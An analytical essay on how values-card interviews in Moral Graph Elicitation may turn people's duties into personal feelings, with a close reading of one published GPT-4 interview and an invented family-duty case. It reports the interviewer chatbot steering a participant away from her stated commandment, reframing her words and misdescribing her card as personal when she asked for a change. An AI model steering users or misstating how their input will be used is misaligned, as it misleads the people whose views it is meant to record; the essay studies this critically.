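# How values-card interviews handle people who reason from roles and duties

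## How a values-card interview works and where a duty could be lost

A values card is a short written statement of what a person attends to when making a certain kind of choice. It has a title, a one-sentence summary and a list of the things the person looks for, usually three or four. A language model writes the card after interviewing the person by chat. The cards are meant to guide AI systems. A chatbot that millions of people consult will get requests for advice on subjects where people disagree about the right reply, such as abortion and disobedient children. One proposal is to use a large collection of cards from ordinary people to decide how the chatbot should respond.

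The proposal comes from the Meaning Alignment Institute, a research organisation. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) describe it most fully in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* and call the process Moral Graph Elicitation (MGE).

The interview centers on asking people what they pay attention to when they choose. Many people would instead explain an important decision by naming a role they hold or something they owe, such as "I'm the eldest son," "a teacher can't do that," or "my religion forbids it." When asked about attention, they might accurately describe the duty in new words, or they might describe a personal feeling that happens to accompany it. Nobody seems to have run an experiment to find out which happens, so the evidence is indirect, starting with the design of the interview.

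### The purpose of MGE and the 2023 trial

Klingefjord and colleagues want an "alignment target", a data structure precise enough to train a model against. They split the work into eliciting values from people, reconciling those values, and training the model. Their paper covers the first two steps.

Klingefjord and colleagues think existing methods record too little about what people value. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, paid workers compare possible replies, and a developer can gather many comparisons without learning what any worker valued. Another method gives the model a short list of written principles. When the AI company Anthropic collected such principles from the public, the results included "The AI should be fun". The researchers doubt that two people who vote for a sentence like that have the same value in mind, or any value at all.

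In 2023, with a grant from OpenAI, the institute tried MGE on 500 Americans. It recruited them through Prolific, an online platform for paid research participants, and matched the sample to the US population by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant picked one of three messages that a user might send to ChatGPT. In one, a Christian girl who is considering an abortion asks what to do. In another, a parent says a ten-year-old sits at the computer and won't do his homework, and wants him to behave. In the last, a user asks for a description of the weapons that the January 6th rioters used.

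The median session took 15 minutes, and 97% of participants produced a card. After duplicates were merged, 85 cards remained. Most participants said the process represented them well.

### What counts as a value

"Value" has a narrow meaning in MGE. Klingefjord and colleagues start from the philosopher Charles Taylor's idea of strong evaluation, a term that *Strong Evaluation Down the Decades* traces to a 1976 paper. According to Taylor, people weigh how much they want each option, but they also see one option as noble and another as mundane. Klingefjord and colleagues base their first definition of values on this idea: "criteria, used in choice, which are not merely instrumental".

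Their example is choosing a restaurant where you can reconnect with a dear friend over dinner. You look for a place that is open and has the intimacy you value. You would use both criteria, but only intimacy counts as a value, because it relates to what you care about in the friendship. Being open matters only because you can't eat there otherwise.

An interviewer needs something more concrete to ask about, so the next concept is the *attentional policy*, a criterion that a person pays attention to when making a choice. Both restaurant criteria are attentional policies. A *constitutive attentional policy* is one that passes Taylor's filter because the person sees attending to it as part of living well, not merely as a means to something else. The final definition of a value is a set of constitutive attentional policies that people often use together in some shared kind of choice. The values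 card displays that set.

Values cards are meant to distinguish between people who use the same word for different values. Klingefjord and colleagues give three cards that could all be called honesty. Someone with the first card attends to the limits of the evidence behind a claim, someone with the second to how the listener might misread a phrase, and someone with the third to bodily sensations that show whether the speaker fully endorses the words.

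A duty can count as a value on these terms, at least at first. Klingefjord and colleagues take "not merely instrumental" to mean that the criterion must connect to something the chooser wants to "uphold, honor, or cherish", and people do uphold and honour their duties. The difficulty starts with "living well". Suppose a nurse stays with a dying patient after her shift ends because, she says, a nurse doesn't leave at such a moment. If asked whether staying is part of living well for her, she may agree. Her answer would be true, but it would give a different reason from the one she acted on.

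Many people think of honesty as something they owe to the person they are talking to, but none of the twelve lines on the three honesty cards mentions an obligation. The cards give some idea of what a finished card tends to look like. They aren't evidence that a duty was lost, since the paper uses them to illustrate the format and doesn't tie them to anyone who had spoken of obligation.

### From first message to finished card

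The session opens by showing the participant the chosen scenario and asking what ChatGPT should consider in its response. After the participant types a first reaction, GPT-4, the OpenAI model that ran the interviews, improvises its questions, under instructions to use one or more of four strategies.

The chatbot usually begins with what Klingefjord and colleagues call *similar choices*, asking what the participant pays attention to when choosing by the value they are trying to express. If the participant can't answer, it can turn to *the user's history* and ask for a story about a time when they lived by that value or one like it. If no story comes to mind, it can ask about *role models*, including whom the participant admires for embodying the value and what that person would pay attention to.

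The strategy called *underlying good* is for participants who reply with a slogan or a rule. The chatbot asks what they attend to when deciding that the rule is right, and what good thing the rule is there to enable. The second question assumes that the rule serves some further good, which is fair for many rules. A parent who forbids screens after nine, for example, can say what the rule is for. But a person who keeps a promise because she made it, or a commandment because God gave it, may have no further good to offer.

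*OpenAI x DFT*, the Meaning Alignment Institute's October 2023 report on the trial, acknowledges in a footnote that the assumption sometimes fails: "There is not always an underlying value beneath a rule." The note adds that the chatbot then tends to find something else that really matters to the user. The institute seems untroubled by this. It is probably harmless for a participant who had merely picked up a catchphrase, but if the rule was someone's whole reason, the chatbot has moved the conversation away from that reason.

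Of the four strategies, the stories and role models seem better suited to capturing duties. A participant could well describe a grandmother who did what her position required of her. But all four end by asking what somebody paid attention to, so the grandmother's obligation reaches the card only if the participant describes it as something to pay attention to.

Once the chatbot has a set of attentional policies, its instructions are to check that they are constitutive and not merely instrumental. Duties of obedience could easily fail this check. A soldier may regard his commander's permission as the entire moral question, but when he attends to whether he has it, he appears to be checking a practical condition, much like the diner who checks that the restaurant is open. Klingefjord and colleagues don't discuss such a case, and it would take transcripts to show how the chatbot handles one.

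The language model writes the card in response to the card-writing prompt, which is separate from the prompt that runs the interview. A duty could therefore be lost at two points, and each would need a different fix. The interview questions may lead the participant to stop mentioning the duty, or the participant may insist on it throughout and the model may still leave it off the card.

The main safeguard is that participants can edit the card until it satisfies them, but the card they see may have been written after somebody else's interview. Before showing anyone a new card, the software looks for similar cards from earlier participants and asks a language model whether any of them expresses the same value. If one does, the participant sees the earlier card and says how well it fits. The search for similar cards compares only the attentional policies, not the titles or summaries. Similarly,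 in a talk on *What are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?*, Klingefjord tells the audience that they can ignore the title and description and that the list of policies is the important part.

Two women might visit the same sick neighbour, one because she is fond of him and the other because her congregation assigned her. At his bedside they may notice the same things, such as whether he has eaten and whether he wants to talk. They would then meet one condition for merging two cards, which is that people following either list would attend to the same things. Another condition is that each would feel the other's card fully captures what she cares about. That should keep their cards separate, provided the model can detect a difference that neither list contains.

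After completing a card, each participant reads three short stories written by GPT-4. In each story, a fictional person moves from living by one card to living by another, and the participant judges whether that person became wiser. If participants broadly agree that the person did, the second card ranks as wiser than the first in that context. The cards and judgments form a network called the *moral graph*, and a ranking algorithm selects the top cards for each context as candidates to guide a model. Only cards enter the graph, so a duty left off the card during the interview can't be added later.

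### Why the interviewer steers people off rules

Klingefjord and colleagues say that people are not used to describing their values as attentional policies and usually resort to "goals, norms, rules or slogans". They have defensible reasons for treating this as an obstacle.

Words like "family" and "justice" are too vague for a developer to judge a chatbot's reply against, because they leave open what to do and when. The trial report also discusses a specific instruction, to send the girl in the abortion scenario to her local religious leader. Asking for the reason behind it might reveal that the participant wants her to have wise mentors, real people who can advise her well. A model can apply that reason in many conversations, including ones with users who have no religious leader.

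The institute also holds that disagreement about values is at least partly an illusion, which arises because people argue over slogans and ideological commitments without asking what lies beneath them. The trial offers some support. Of 71 possible links between cards with enough votes to consider, the institute dropped only 2 because participants disagreed about which card was wiser. That is striking agreement for a trial that included supporters of both parties and a question on abortion, but less so if the interview had already removed what the participants would have fought over. "She should have wise mentors" is easier for an atheist to accept than "she should obey her pastor", partly because it doesn't require her to obey anyone. The figures can't show how much of the agreement was already there and how much the rewording produced.

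The institute also expects that manipulation would seldom get a marketing slogan or a newly promoted social norm onto the moral graph. A political campaign can get thousands of people repeating a phrase within a week, but it can't so easily give them the detailed familiarity that comes from repeatedly choosing by a value. A duty that someone has practised for thirty years should do well on this test, since the person will know in detail what fulfilling it involves. However, the card records that detail and may leave out the obligation.

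*Introducing Democratic Fine-Tuning*, a Meaning Alignment Institute design post from before the trial, applies the same reasoning to views the institute finds repugnant. Democratic fine-tuning was the institute's early name for the project. A participant who offers "white supremacy" as a value should come out of the interview with something relatable, such as protecting their community. Few people will object to that, but the same method would also turn a good commitment, or one unfamiliar to the designers, into an acceptable motive.

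The designers know that people reason from social positions. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025), a later paper whose core contributors include all three MGE authors, criticises economists' models of preference for reducing social meanings to private utilities. It points out that people may decide by asking what is appropriate for their role and calls for models of value that handle shared norms and social roles better, though it concedes that such models are "still mostly theoretical". Yet it also lists "Family Values" beside "Abolish the Police" as the kind of slogan that contaminates a survey of values, while allowing that either phrase may be shorthand for a more complex position.

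So the dispute is over whether a stated duty is shorthand or the speaker's actual reason. Unpacking "a son looks after his parents" helps the speaker and anyone who has to act on the card if the phrase is shorthand, but it may replace the speaker's reason if the duty itself is the reason. It is probably shorthand for some people and a reason for others, and the interviewer would have to find out which before choosing its next question.

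### Four things a restatement can drop

*Role-based reasoning* means deciding what to do based on what one's position requires, such as being a daughter, teacher or believer. A *duty* is something a person believes is required of them, whether or not they want to do it. Some duties come from roles, but others, such as the duty to keep a promise, don't depend on any particular role.

An *individualist restatement* rewords a duty as a personal feeling, preference or source of fulfilment and loses part of what made it a duty. A *framing effect* is a difference in answers caused by how the same question is put. An individualist restatement on a card does not by itself prove a framing effect, because the participant might have talked that way under any questioning. To show that the interview caused it, researchers would have to give comparable people a differently worded interview and compare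 the cards. Klingefjord and colleagues ran comparison groups, but those groups used pol.is, a website where people vote on one another's comments, and not a second version of the interview.

The MGE literature also contains no test for whether a card has kept a duty intact. The four-part checklist in the table is improvised for that purpose, and its examples are invented. It covers the duty's ground (why it binds), scope (whom it binds), addressee (whom the person owes it to) and force (that it is required).

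| Part lost | The duty as stated | A restatement that loses it |
|---|---|---|
| Ground | I fast because God commands it. | I notice how fasting clears my mind. |
| Scope | No doctor may repeat what a patient tells her. | I care about being discreet. |
| Addressee | I owe my neighbour help, because he helped me last winter. | I look for chances to be generous. |
| Force | A witness has to tell the truth. | I value moments when I can speak honestly. |

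Each restatement illustrates the loss of one part of a duty, but most lose more than that. Restating the doctor's duty as caring about being discreet leaves out the requirement, the other doctors and her patient. These losses tend to occur together because a sentence about what I feel or value has no obvious place for anyone else.

A *faithful translation* keeps all four parts, and the card format allows one. The doctor's card could include a line such as "CONFIDENCES from a patient, which any doctor owes it to that patient to keep, because the patient spoke on that understanding". This line has all four parts, and it is an attentional policy because it names something she attends to when deciding whether to speak. But it is longer and more awkward than the lines on the published cards, and a model that has learned to write neat lines might well trim it. A restatement that loses any of the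 four parts is a *distortion*.

Some losses may be improvements. Someone who starts from "a wife obeys her husband" and arrives at a card about mutual respect may have changed their mind about the rule, and 71% of the trial's participants said that the process had clarified their thinking. The checklist can show that the duty has lost its force, but only the person can say whether they gave it up or the rewording removed it. Asking them would mean showing them their first statement next to the card.

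### The same interview outside the United States

Americans may be easy to interview this way if they already tend to explain their choices by what matters to them personally. Klingefjord and colleagues used an American sample because of cost, and they leave open how well the process would work in countries with very different cultures, such as Nigeria, China and the United Arab Emirates.

The Meaning Alignment Institute had already raised the possibility in its design post that the system would work better for Europeans and Americans than for Nigerians. It gave as reasons English fluency, education, and frustration that might make some groups give up. These reasons concern how easily people can complete the interview. But a participant in Lagos could speak perfect English, finish in ten minutes and still get a card that describes her obligation as a feeling.

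The post raises a separate concern, under the heading "leading the witness", that the chatbot could inspire people with cards that don't represent their true position. It doesn't address whether the leading might be stronger for people from some backgrounds than for others. The Meaning Alignment Institute says on a page about its technology that the interviewer double-checks that it isn't "incepting values in people's minds". This check is aimed at values the person doesn't hold. A duty that the interview has turned into a feeling would be harder to catch, because the person usually does have the feeling.

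In its 2023 report, the Meaning Alignment Institute proposed a trial with participants from around the world and 100 cases instead of 3, and estimated that participants and computing would cost $50,000. The follow-up work turned to synthetic data instead. In the grant proposal *Wise AI*, Klingefjord planned to generate synthetic data, fine-tune a model on it and have crowd workers evaluate the model. The Meaning Alignment Institute also lists a large synthetic moral graph among its active projects. Synthetic data can make a graph bigger, but it can't show how people in another country would answer the interviewer. Searches of the web and preprints found no later trial of the interview outside the United States, and the top posts in the Meaning Alignment Institute's newsletter, which run to February 2026, don't announce one.

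## One participant's commandment, from first message to winning card

Klingefjord and colleagues print one interview from the 2023 trial in full. The participant, a Christian woman, had chosen the scenario in which a Christian girl is considering an abortion. She opens with a duty, telling the girl in her first message to do what Jesus would want and not to have the abortion. She writes that life is sacred to God, that the baby feels pain and has a soul, and that "you would be committing murder."

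That message contains all four parts of a duty. The ground is that life is sacred to God. The scope is everyone, since the participant calls the act murder, and murder is wrong whoever commits it. The girl owes the duty to God and, it seems, to the baby. The words "Don't do it" give the duty the force of an order.

The researchers had a language model rate how ideological each participant's first message was, and they chose this interview because its first message got the highest rating of any about abortion. They print it to show that the chatbot can find a value even behind an opening like this, so by their standards the interview went well.

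### The interview

The chatbot thanks her and sums up her position as "you value life as sacred", although she had written that life is sacred to God. She would presumably agree that she values life, but the summary replaces her claim about God with one about herself. Her claim, if true, stays true whatever she values. The chatbot then asks for a personal story about a decision she made based on these values.

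Instead of telling a story, she replies that she is also a Christian and that God says, "Thou shalt not kill". She adds that people in ancient times had ways to abort babies and that God never exempted babies from this law. This is a legal argument that the law covers a practice that already existed because the lawgiver made no exception for it. People can dispute the argument, but it doesn't depend on her own life.

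The chatbot thanks her for her "personal perspective as a Christian" and asks again, this time about a difficult decision in which her faith guided her and what she paid attention to. She describes a time when it didn't guide her. In college, when she was already a Christian, she thought she was pregnant, and she would have had an abortion because she was "more concerned about myself".

Asking for personal history works well if people know their values from living by them. But people can also know a duty from failing in it, or nearly failing, and her story seems to be an example. The chatbot responds that she was torn between her situation and her faith. She hadn't said so, and her account suggests that her faith played little part.

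The chatbot next asks what she pays attention to when she thinks about that time. This already departs from the interview's central question, because remembering a choice is different from making one. She says she notices how much has changed. She has matured in her faith and is no longer pro-choice. The chatbot infers that she values "the process of maturation and reflection". But she had told it what she came to believe, and she would probably think less of the process if it had led her away from her faith.

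The chatbot then asks whether certain "feelings, thoughts, or moments" stand out, and for the first time she describes feelings. She remembers how scared and worried she was. She also says she thinks of how others would feel and that she did not fully consider the outcome of her actions.

The chatbot badly misreads this, treating her account of a mistake as an account of how she makes decisions. It tells her that when she makes decisions, she pays attention to her own fear and worry, considers other people's feelings and reflects on the full outcomes. But she felt that fear when, as she now sees it, she was ready to do the wrong thing, and she had just said that she *didn't* fully consider the outcome.

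She doesn't correct it, but she adds that these elements will help her if she remembers to look to the Bible, which tells Christians what to do in "just about any circumstance". She gives the Bible authority over everything else on the list, but the chatbot next summarizes it as one more item, saying that "in addition to" attending to feelings and outcomes, she consults "religious texts". When the chatbot asks whether this makes her feel more confident and more aligned with her values, she says yes to both, almost in the chatbot's own words.

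That question may have been the check that her policies are constitutive and not merely instrumental. If so, it was a poor check. Most people would say yes out of politeness. Confidence is also a benefit she gets from reading the Bible, and someone who reads it to feel confident is using it as a means, which the check is supposed to screen out. She had given a different reason, that the Bible tells Christians what to do.

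She doesn't mention the commandment or the baby after her second message, and the chatbot asks nothing that would bring either back. It doesn't ask why God's law binds people or whom it binds. It also doesn't ask what good the rule protects, although its instructions suggest that question for people who open with a rule, and she would have had an answer. She talks about being scared only once, directly after a question about feelings. That order is what we would expect if the questions were shaping her answers, but without a second interview to compare, we can't know what she would have told a different interviewer.

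### The card beside her words

The chatbot then presents a card called "Religious Adherence". The table pairs each part of the card with the closest thing she had said by then.

| On the card | The closest thing she had said | Did she supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| "ChatGPT should help the user adhere to their religious beliefs." | Do what Jesus would want. | Partly. Obedience is her idea, but she spoke only of Christianity. |
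| "SITUATIONS where the user's religious beliefs guide their decisions" | The Bible tells Christians what to do. | Mostly. She credited the guidance to the Bible and not to anyone's beliefs. |
| "FEELINGS of loyalty and blessing when adhering to religious principles" | She had been scared and worried, and the Bible makes her more confident. | No. |
| "ACTIONS that align with the user's religious beliefs" | Do what Jesus would want. | Mostly. The talk of aligning actions came from the chatbot. |
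| "CONSEQUENCES of not adhering to religious beliefs" | Abortion is murder, and she had not fully considered the outcome of her actions. | Partly. She named particular consequences, and the card names none. |

She doesn't mention loyalty or blessing in her answers. GPT-4 may have inferred them from her general tone, or they may be another participant's words, if the software matched her to an existing card. Klingefjord and colleagues don't say which happened.

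She may well feel both. Her reaction to the card begins "Yes exactly", and people can recognise things about themselves that they wouldn't have volunteered. But the card's only line about feelings describes two that she hadn't mentioned.

The card leaves out the commandment and, more surprisingly, almost all of her own story. Most of the chatbot's questions were about her past and her feelings, yet the card has nothing about a frightened student, thinking of others, or a change of mind. It would look different if the interview had simply turned her duty into feelings and the model had written those down.

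This woman's experience would have been useful, since she had once been in nearly the same position as the girl in the scenario. Klingefjord and colleagues treat such experience as a form of expertise. They searched the chats for participants who said they had had an abortion or considered one, and found 60. The most common card among them, "Informed Autonomy", came up in 22% of their conversations and rose in the ranking as more participants voted. The woman in the transcript would probably count as one of the 60. Neither card mentions that she had learned from her experience that she had been wrong.

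The losses therefore seem to have happened at both points where a duty can go missing. The interview questions led away from the commandment. She then brought up the Bible again unprompted, and the card replaced it with "religious beliefs".

### Her objection

The chatbot asks whether the card is accurate and what changes she would suggest. She answers "Yes exactly", as long as the person is a Christian. According to her Bible, other religions are false and Jesus is the only way to the Father, so she says encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist to adhere to their faith would be "a violation of mine".

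This is another duty, and she states it more plainly than anything she has said since the commandment. She is also asking for an edit, because she has noticed that "the user's religious beliefs" covers every religion and she wants it to cover only one.

The chatbot explains the card to her and leaves it unchanged. It says the card is "specific to your personal values" and wouldn't guide interactions with all users, and that ChatGPT would respect the beliefs of people of other religions. She says no, she can't encourage anyone to follow a false God. The chatbot asks her to think only about her own interactions with ChatGPT. "Yes but only with fellow Christians," she replies. The chatbot thanks her for submitting her value, and no revised card appears in the paper.

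The chatbot misdescribed her card by offering her something like a private setting, which the process doesn't have. The session had opened with a request that she help decide how ChatGPT should respond to "questions like this one", whoever sends them. The Meaning Alignment Institute describes its goal as one fine-tuned model that works across ideological groups and cultures. Her card could have lost the vote, but the chatbot couldn't have known that, and it didn't present the matter as a vote.

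The reassurance also missed her point. She was refusing to take part in helping other people do what she believes is wrong; she wasn't worried that ChatGPT would treat her badly. Someone who objects to a policy for that reason isn't reassured to hear that it respects her own preferences too.

There is a good reason not to build a public chatbot to her specification. Muslims and Buddhists will use it, and they have a right to advice that doesn't steer them towards Jesus. But MGE already handles views that other people can't accept by letting those people vote. The card could have read "ChatGPT should help Christians obey the Bible and should not encourage other religions." Other participants could have rejected it, and the graph would have shown that somebody held the view and that most people didn't. Instead, the card that went in left out the condition she had attached in three consecutive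 messages, so a Muslim could happily endorse it.

The exchange is also evidence about how much of the trial's agreement came from rewording. Her real disagreement with believers in other religions disappeared in the rewording, before anyone could vote on it.

### What remained of the duty

The commandment mattered to the participant because God had spoken, and the card leaves that reason out. On the card, a religious requirement matters because the user believes in it, which lets the same card serve people of any faith.

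The card narrows her view in one way and widens it in another. She thinks the law against killing binds everyone, including people who have never opened a Bible, but the card covers only what follows from each user's own beliefs. She would help only Christians to follow their religion, and the card extends that help to everyone.

The card mentions neither God nor the baby, so it also leaves out whom the duty is owed to. The word "loyalty" might have preserved a trace of this, since loyalty is normally owed to someone, but on the card it is loyalty to "religious principles".

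The "Religious Adherence" card keeps some of the commandment's force. A person can fail to adhere to a belief, and the card has a line about the consequences of failing. A card about the comfort people find in prayer would have lost even that. Anyone who reads "Religious Adherence" will understand that believers face demands and that ignoring them has consequences, but not who makes the demands or who suffers the consequences.

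By the standard set earlier, this is a distortion, though a milder one than a card made up entirely of feelings. The format allowed a more faithful line, such as "The COMMANDMENT against killing, which God gave to everyone and which protects the unborn child". A person could attend to that when advising the girl. The line takes a side on abortion, as the participant did. Klingefjord and colleagues would presumably object to that, and add that the line brings the argument no closer to being resolved.

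### The winning card in her branch

In an appendix on resistance to ideological rhetoric, Klingefjord and colleagues call the card that came out of this interview "a substantial reduction in ideology". They measure ideology by prompting a language model to give a score from 1 to 5. According to the prompt, a response is ideological if it echoes political slogans and ignores the specifics of the question, if it includes "strong normative judgments about the lives of others", or if it aims to persuade.

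The middle criterion is a problem for anyone who reasons from duties, because believing that a duty binds everyone means making a judgment about other people's lives. By this test, "Nobody may torture a prisoner" would count as ideological, and "I care about treating prisoners gently" probably wouldn't. The score can therefore fall only because a participant no longer applies a duty to everyone, and the researchers would record that as an improvement.

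The reduction continued in the graph. Her card, "Religious Adherence", joined a branch of cards about religion, where participants ranked "Faith-anchored personal growth" as the wisest. Under that card, ChatGPT should consider the user's personal relationship with their faith and the importance of their personal conscience. The woman began with what God says. Her card is about what the user believes, and the winning card is about how the user relates to those beliefs and grows through them.

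Many Christians think of conscience as the place where they hear God's law, so for them following it means obeying God, which isn't necessarily individualist. The voters may also have been religious. The software shows each participant the three stories closest in theme to their own card, so people with religious cards were the most likely to judge the religious branch. Klingefjord and colleagues don't break those votes down by religion. If most of the voters were believers, the winning card may fairly represent the way many American Christians talk about faith, and this woman may have been in the minority.

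"Personal growth" is harder to reconcile with her first message. She says she has matured in her faith, but she counts this as growth because it led her to accept a prohibition. A card that mentions the growth but not the prohibition would fit someone who had moved in the opposite direction equally well.

### Curiosity and discipline

Klingefjord and colleagues don't print the GPT-4 story that linked the religious cards, but they print one from the parenting scenario. Participants judged a card called "Igniting Curiosity" wiser than "Inspiring Discipline" when motivation is an issue.

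GPT-4 builds such a story in steps. It first has to state what both values "were really about". Here it wrote that the narrator had wanted to instil discipline in order to "foster a sense of achievement and personal growth". Next it has to state what the narrator now understands about the old value, in this case that curiosity can drive growth and achievement more powerfully than discipline alone. It then explains how the old attentional policies change. For instance, guiding people towards their passions replaces strategies for instilling discipline.

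Participants see only the two cards and the finished story. The story's narrator used to stick to routines and felt exhausted and uninspired. A chat with a friend about astronomy prompts the narrator to read about the subject for hours, without needing "discipline or force". The narrator concludes that curiosity leads to growth in a more enjoyable and sustainable way.

The scenario was about what a parent should do for a son who is neglecting his schoolwork, but the story is about an adult who finds a hobby, with no parent or child in it. It would be hard to conclude from it that the narrator had become less wise, but a voter could agree with every word and still think that a ten-year-old has to do his homework whether or not it interests him.

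The important step seems to be GPT-4's explanation of what both values were really about. Some parents teach discipline because they think they owe it to the child, or because they think the child owes his teacher the work. The discipline card includes no such reason, only examples, role models, strategies and a sense of achievement. GPT-4 had to add a reason that would also fit curiosity, and it used personal growth, the same phrase that appears in the title of the winning religious card. That phrase is an obvious choice when a reason has to suit everybody, but two instances don't establish a habit.

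The stories could add to a shift that began in the interview. If the card no longer includes the reason for the duty, the story supplies a new one, probably something the narrator wants. The narrator then finds a better way to get it, and participants reasonably agree that this is wiser, without being asked to judge the original duty.

The definition of "wiser" makes this more likely. In MGE, one value is wiser than another if a person who learns to choose by it no longer needs the old one in that context, perhaps because the new value clarifies what mattered about the old. That fits discipline well if discipline was a means to achievement, but it fits a promise badly. If I owe you money, I can come to understand the debt much better and still owe it, usually until I repay you or you let me off. Klingefjord and colleagues count it as an advantage that their definition doesn't rely on "some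 final justification, like a categorical imperative", but the woman in the transcript had offered that kind of justification.

This doesn't prove that the stories changed anyone's vote. Participants could see both cards and could answer no or not sure. Many people who had never read the story would also say that curiosity works better than discipline on a bored ten-year-old. Participants ranked neither igniting curiosity nor fostering a healthy family environment above the other, and the researchers treat a move between those two as a change of focus.

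But the researchers wrote the prompts so that the stories would imply a gain in wisdom. They acknowledge that more work is needed on how far "a convincing story" can sway people, and that GPT-4's biases could affect which changes sound plausible. Such biases may matter for religion. Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith* (2026) covers three studies that found AI systems sidelining religious perspectives when people ask for advice, although the studies looked at a different task and later models. Klingefjord and colleagues suggest replacing the generated stories with real ones from participants' chats. It would also help to show some voters a story about the opposite change, in which someone drifts between enthusiasms until a strict teacher makes them finish something.

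### What the satisfaction figures can show

The woman approved her card with reservations, but participants as a whole were more enthusiastic. Nearly all of them produced a card, and 89.1% felt well represented by the process. The researchers later asked participants about cards that the software had merged, and 95% felt that the merged version represented them well.

Klingefjord and colleagues examined whether people who, like her, began with a strong statement felt differently about the result. They sorted participants into three groups by how ideological their first message was and compared the groups' answers to the question "Did the values you submitted and voted for express what you care about?" The researchers had thought that very ideological participants might find the process dishonest and feel that it was trying to convert them, but they found no correlation between how ideological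 the first message was and how participants answered.

This is decent evidence against the simplest version of the worry. People who open with a commandment or a slogan don't generally leave feeling cheated, and more of them surely would have if the process had overridden their convictions.

Participants' approval is much weaker evidence that the cards kept what they had said. Suppose a judge reads "I care about treating people fairly" on her card. She will agree that it expresses what she cares about, but she would probably also agree with "I am bound to apply the law to everyone alike". If she sees only one of these, her approval doesn't show which she would have chosen. No participant in the trial saw an alternative card that kept the duty, so the figures can't rule out that the interview steered people away from it. Successful steering would also produce high satisfaction, because people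 who have accepted a new description of themselves will like the card that contains it.

A smaller problem is that the survey question asks about both the values people submitted and the values they voted for. Someone who was lukewarm about her own card but liked the ones she voted for could answer yes.

The trial compared MGE with two samples of 300 Americans who used the voting site pol.is, and MGE scored higher on every relevant question. In one sample, people voted on comments about the abortion scenario, and the first 25 comments came straight from MGE participants' opening messages. These voters responded to statements that no interviewer had reworded, and they felt less well represented than people with cards did. However, they mostly saw strangers' statements, whereas MGE participants saw cards made from their own interviews, or at least matched to them. It would be more useful to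 compare a person's own first message with that person's own card.

In its 2023 report on the trial, the Meaning Alignment Institute states that people endorse the cards as representing what they care about "even more than their prior responses". If that is right, it is the best available answer to the suspicion that the interview steers people, but the institute doesn't explain in the report how it measured this.

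Another figure, 89%, needs care because Klingefjord and colleagues describe it in two ways. The section on legitimacy reports that participants saw their own card beside two neighbours from the graph, one that others had voted wiser and one less wise, and 89% agreed that their card had ended up in a fair position. The appendix that discusses the woman's card cites the same section for a stronger result, that in 89% of cases people with a "less wise" card endorsed the winning card over their own.

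Those are different things to agree to. Voters can accept that their party lost a fair election without changing parties. On the weaker reading, this woman would accept being outvoted by Christians who emphasise conscience, while on the stronger one she would now think they are wiser than she is. The legitimacy section's version seems safer because that section describes the question participants answered. The paper doesn't report her answer.

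Klingefjord and colleagues could reply that this account underrates the participants. Most said the process had clarified their thinking, and some may have started with the rule that came to mind first, then found something they cared about more. The institute adds that Republicans reported more clarity than Democrats and endorsed their values even more strongly. One would expect the opposite if the interview mainly erased conservative religious convictions. But party is a rough guide to how anyone reasons about duty, and many Republicans may have been pleasantly surprised that an AI company wanted their views.

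People who feel clearer after a 15-minute chat may also have been led. The feeling would mean more if it lasted. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024), which summarises the work of the ten funded teams, notes that many of them found public opinion changed often, even from day to day. The institute could have shown people their cards again after a month. It warns that participants were judging only the process, and that satisfaction will probably fall once a moral graph has real consequences. For this woman, one such consequence might be seeing ChatGPT help a Buddhist to be a better Buddhist.

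### Other transcripts

One interview can't show how often any of this happens. The woman's opening message was the most ideological in its scenario, so more could be lost from it than from most. A participant who began with "be kind to her" might have lost nothing. But the selection is also biased the other way, because the researchers chose this interview from all the transcripts as an example of the process working.

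A count would need the rest of the chats, and nobody seems to have published one. The institute announced that it was releasing open data on the participants, their experience and their contributions, and an export of the moral graph. The public repository that OpenAI (2023) set up for its grant teams also has a folder for the project. The graph alone wouldn't be enough, because it starts from the finished cards. If the released files include the conversations, a researcher could check, for every participant who opened with a duty, which of the duty's four parts reached the card.

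## A family duty put through the same questions

The Christian woman in the transcript was saying what a stranger should do, and she thought the commandment bound everyone. A family duty often falls on only one person, who may never have needed to put it into words. The one interview that Klingefjord and colleagues print in full isn't about a duty of this kind, so this section uses an invented case. The case can show what might happen to a duty under each kind of question, and how much depends on what the interviewer picks out of the answers, but it can't show how often an interview turns a duty into something else.

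Irene is 34 and the eldest of three. Two years ago an engineering firm in Rotterdam offered her a job she had wanted since university. Her father had just had a stroke, and he could no longer live alone or say more than a few words. Her brothers told her to go and offered to pay for a nurse, and her friends agreed with them. She turned the job down because, in her view, caring for a parent falls to the eldest child. She isn't bitter about it and would do the same again.

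Suppose the chatbot shows Irene this message from a user: "I've been offered a job abroad, but my father is ill. What should I do?" Irene types that the user should stay if her father's care falls to her. Irene adds that she stayed for that reason herself.

### Irene's answers

A real session might use only one or two of the four strategies, but it is worth putting all of them to her.

For the *similar choices* question, the chatbot asks what she pays attention to when she makes a choice like this. "There wasn't much to choose," she says. "He couldn't manage, and I'm the eldest." Her answer is complete, but it gives the chatbot very little to list. So it asks what else she notices, and she says whether he has taken his tablets and whether he is frightened at night. Both are true, but they describe how she looks after him now and don't explain why she turned down Rotterdam. A good nurse would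 notice the same things.

With *underlying good*, it asks what good the rule about the eldest is meant to enable. "I suppose it means old people get looked after," she says. "But the nurse would have looked after him. It was still mine to do." She answers the question, then takes the answer back. A careful interviewer would ask what she meant by "mine", though it would be much easier to write a card about looking after old people.

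For *the user's history*, she describes phoning the firm. She felt sick before the call and calm afterwards, and then she went to make her father's dinner. If the chatbot asks what she paid attention to, she will probably mention the calm, because she remembers it best. She can't have based the decision on it, since she felt it only after deciding.

When asked about *role models*, Irene names the aunt who nursed her grandmother for nine years. She says her aunt would pay attention to "what my grandmother needed, and whose job it was." This is the most useful of the four answers because Irene doesn't have to describe her own inner life, and she brings up her aunt's position in the family unprompted. But the answer is invented, and a real participant might just as easily have praised her aunt's patience.

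The same questions would also help another woman in Irene's position who discovered, while answering them, that she had stayed because of love and had talked about the eldest child's duty mainly to spare her brothers' feelings.

### Two cards from one interview

A language model could write either of these cards from Irene's answers.

| | Loving Presence | Care Owed to a Father |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | ChatGPT should help the user stay close to a parent who needs them. | ChatGPT should help the user do what they owe a parent who can't manage alone. |
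| Line 1 | MOMENTS when a parent is frightened, especially at night | NEEDS that a father can't meet himself and that his children owe it to him to meet |
| Line 2 | SIGNS that he has what he needs | The child whose JOB it is, starting with the eldest |
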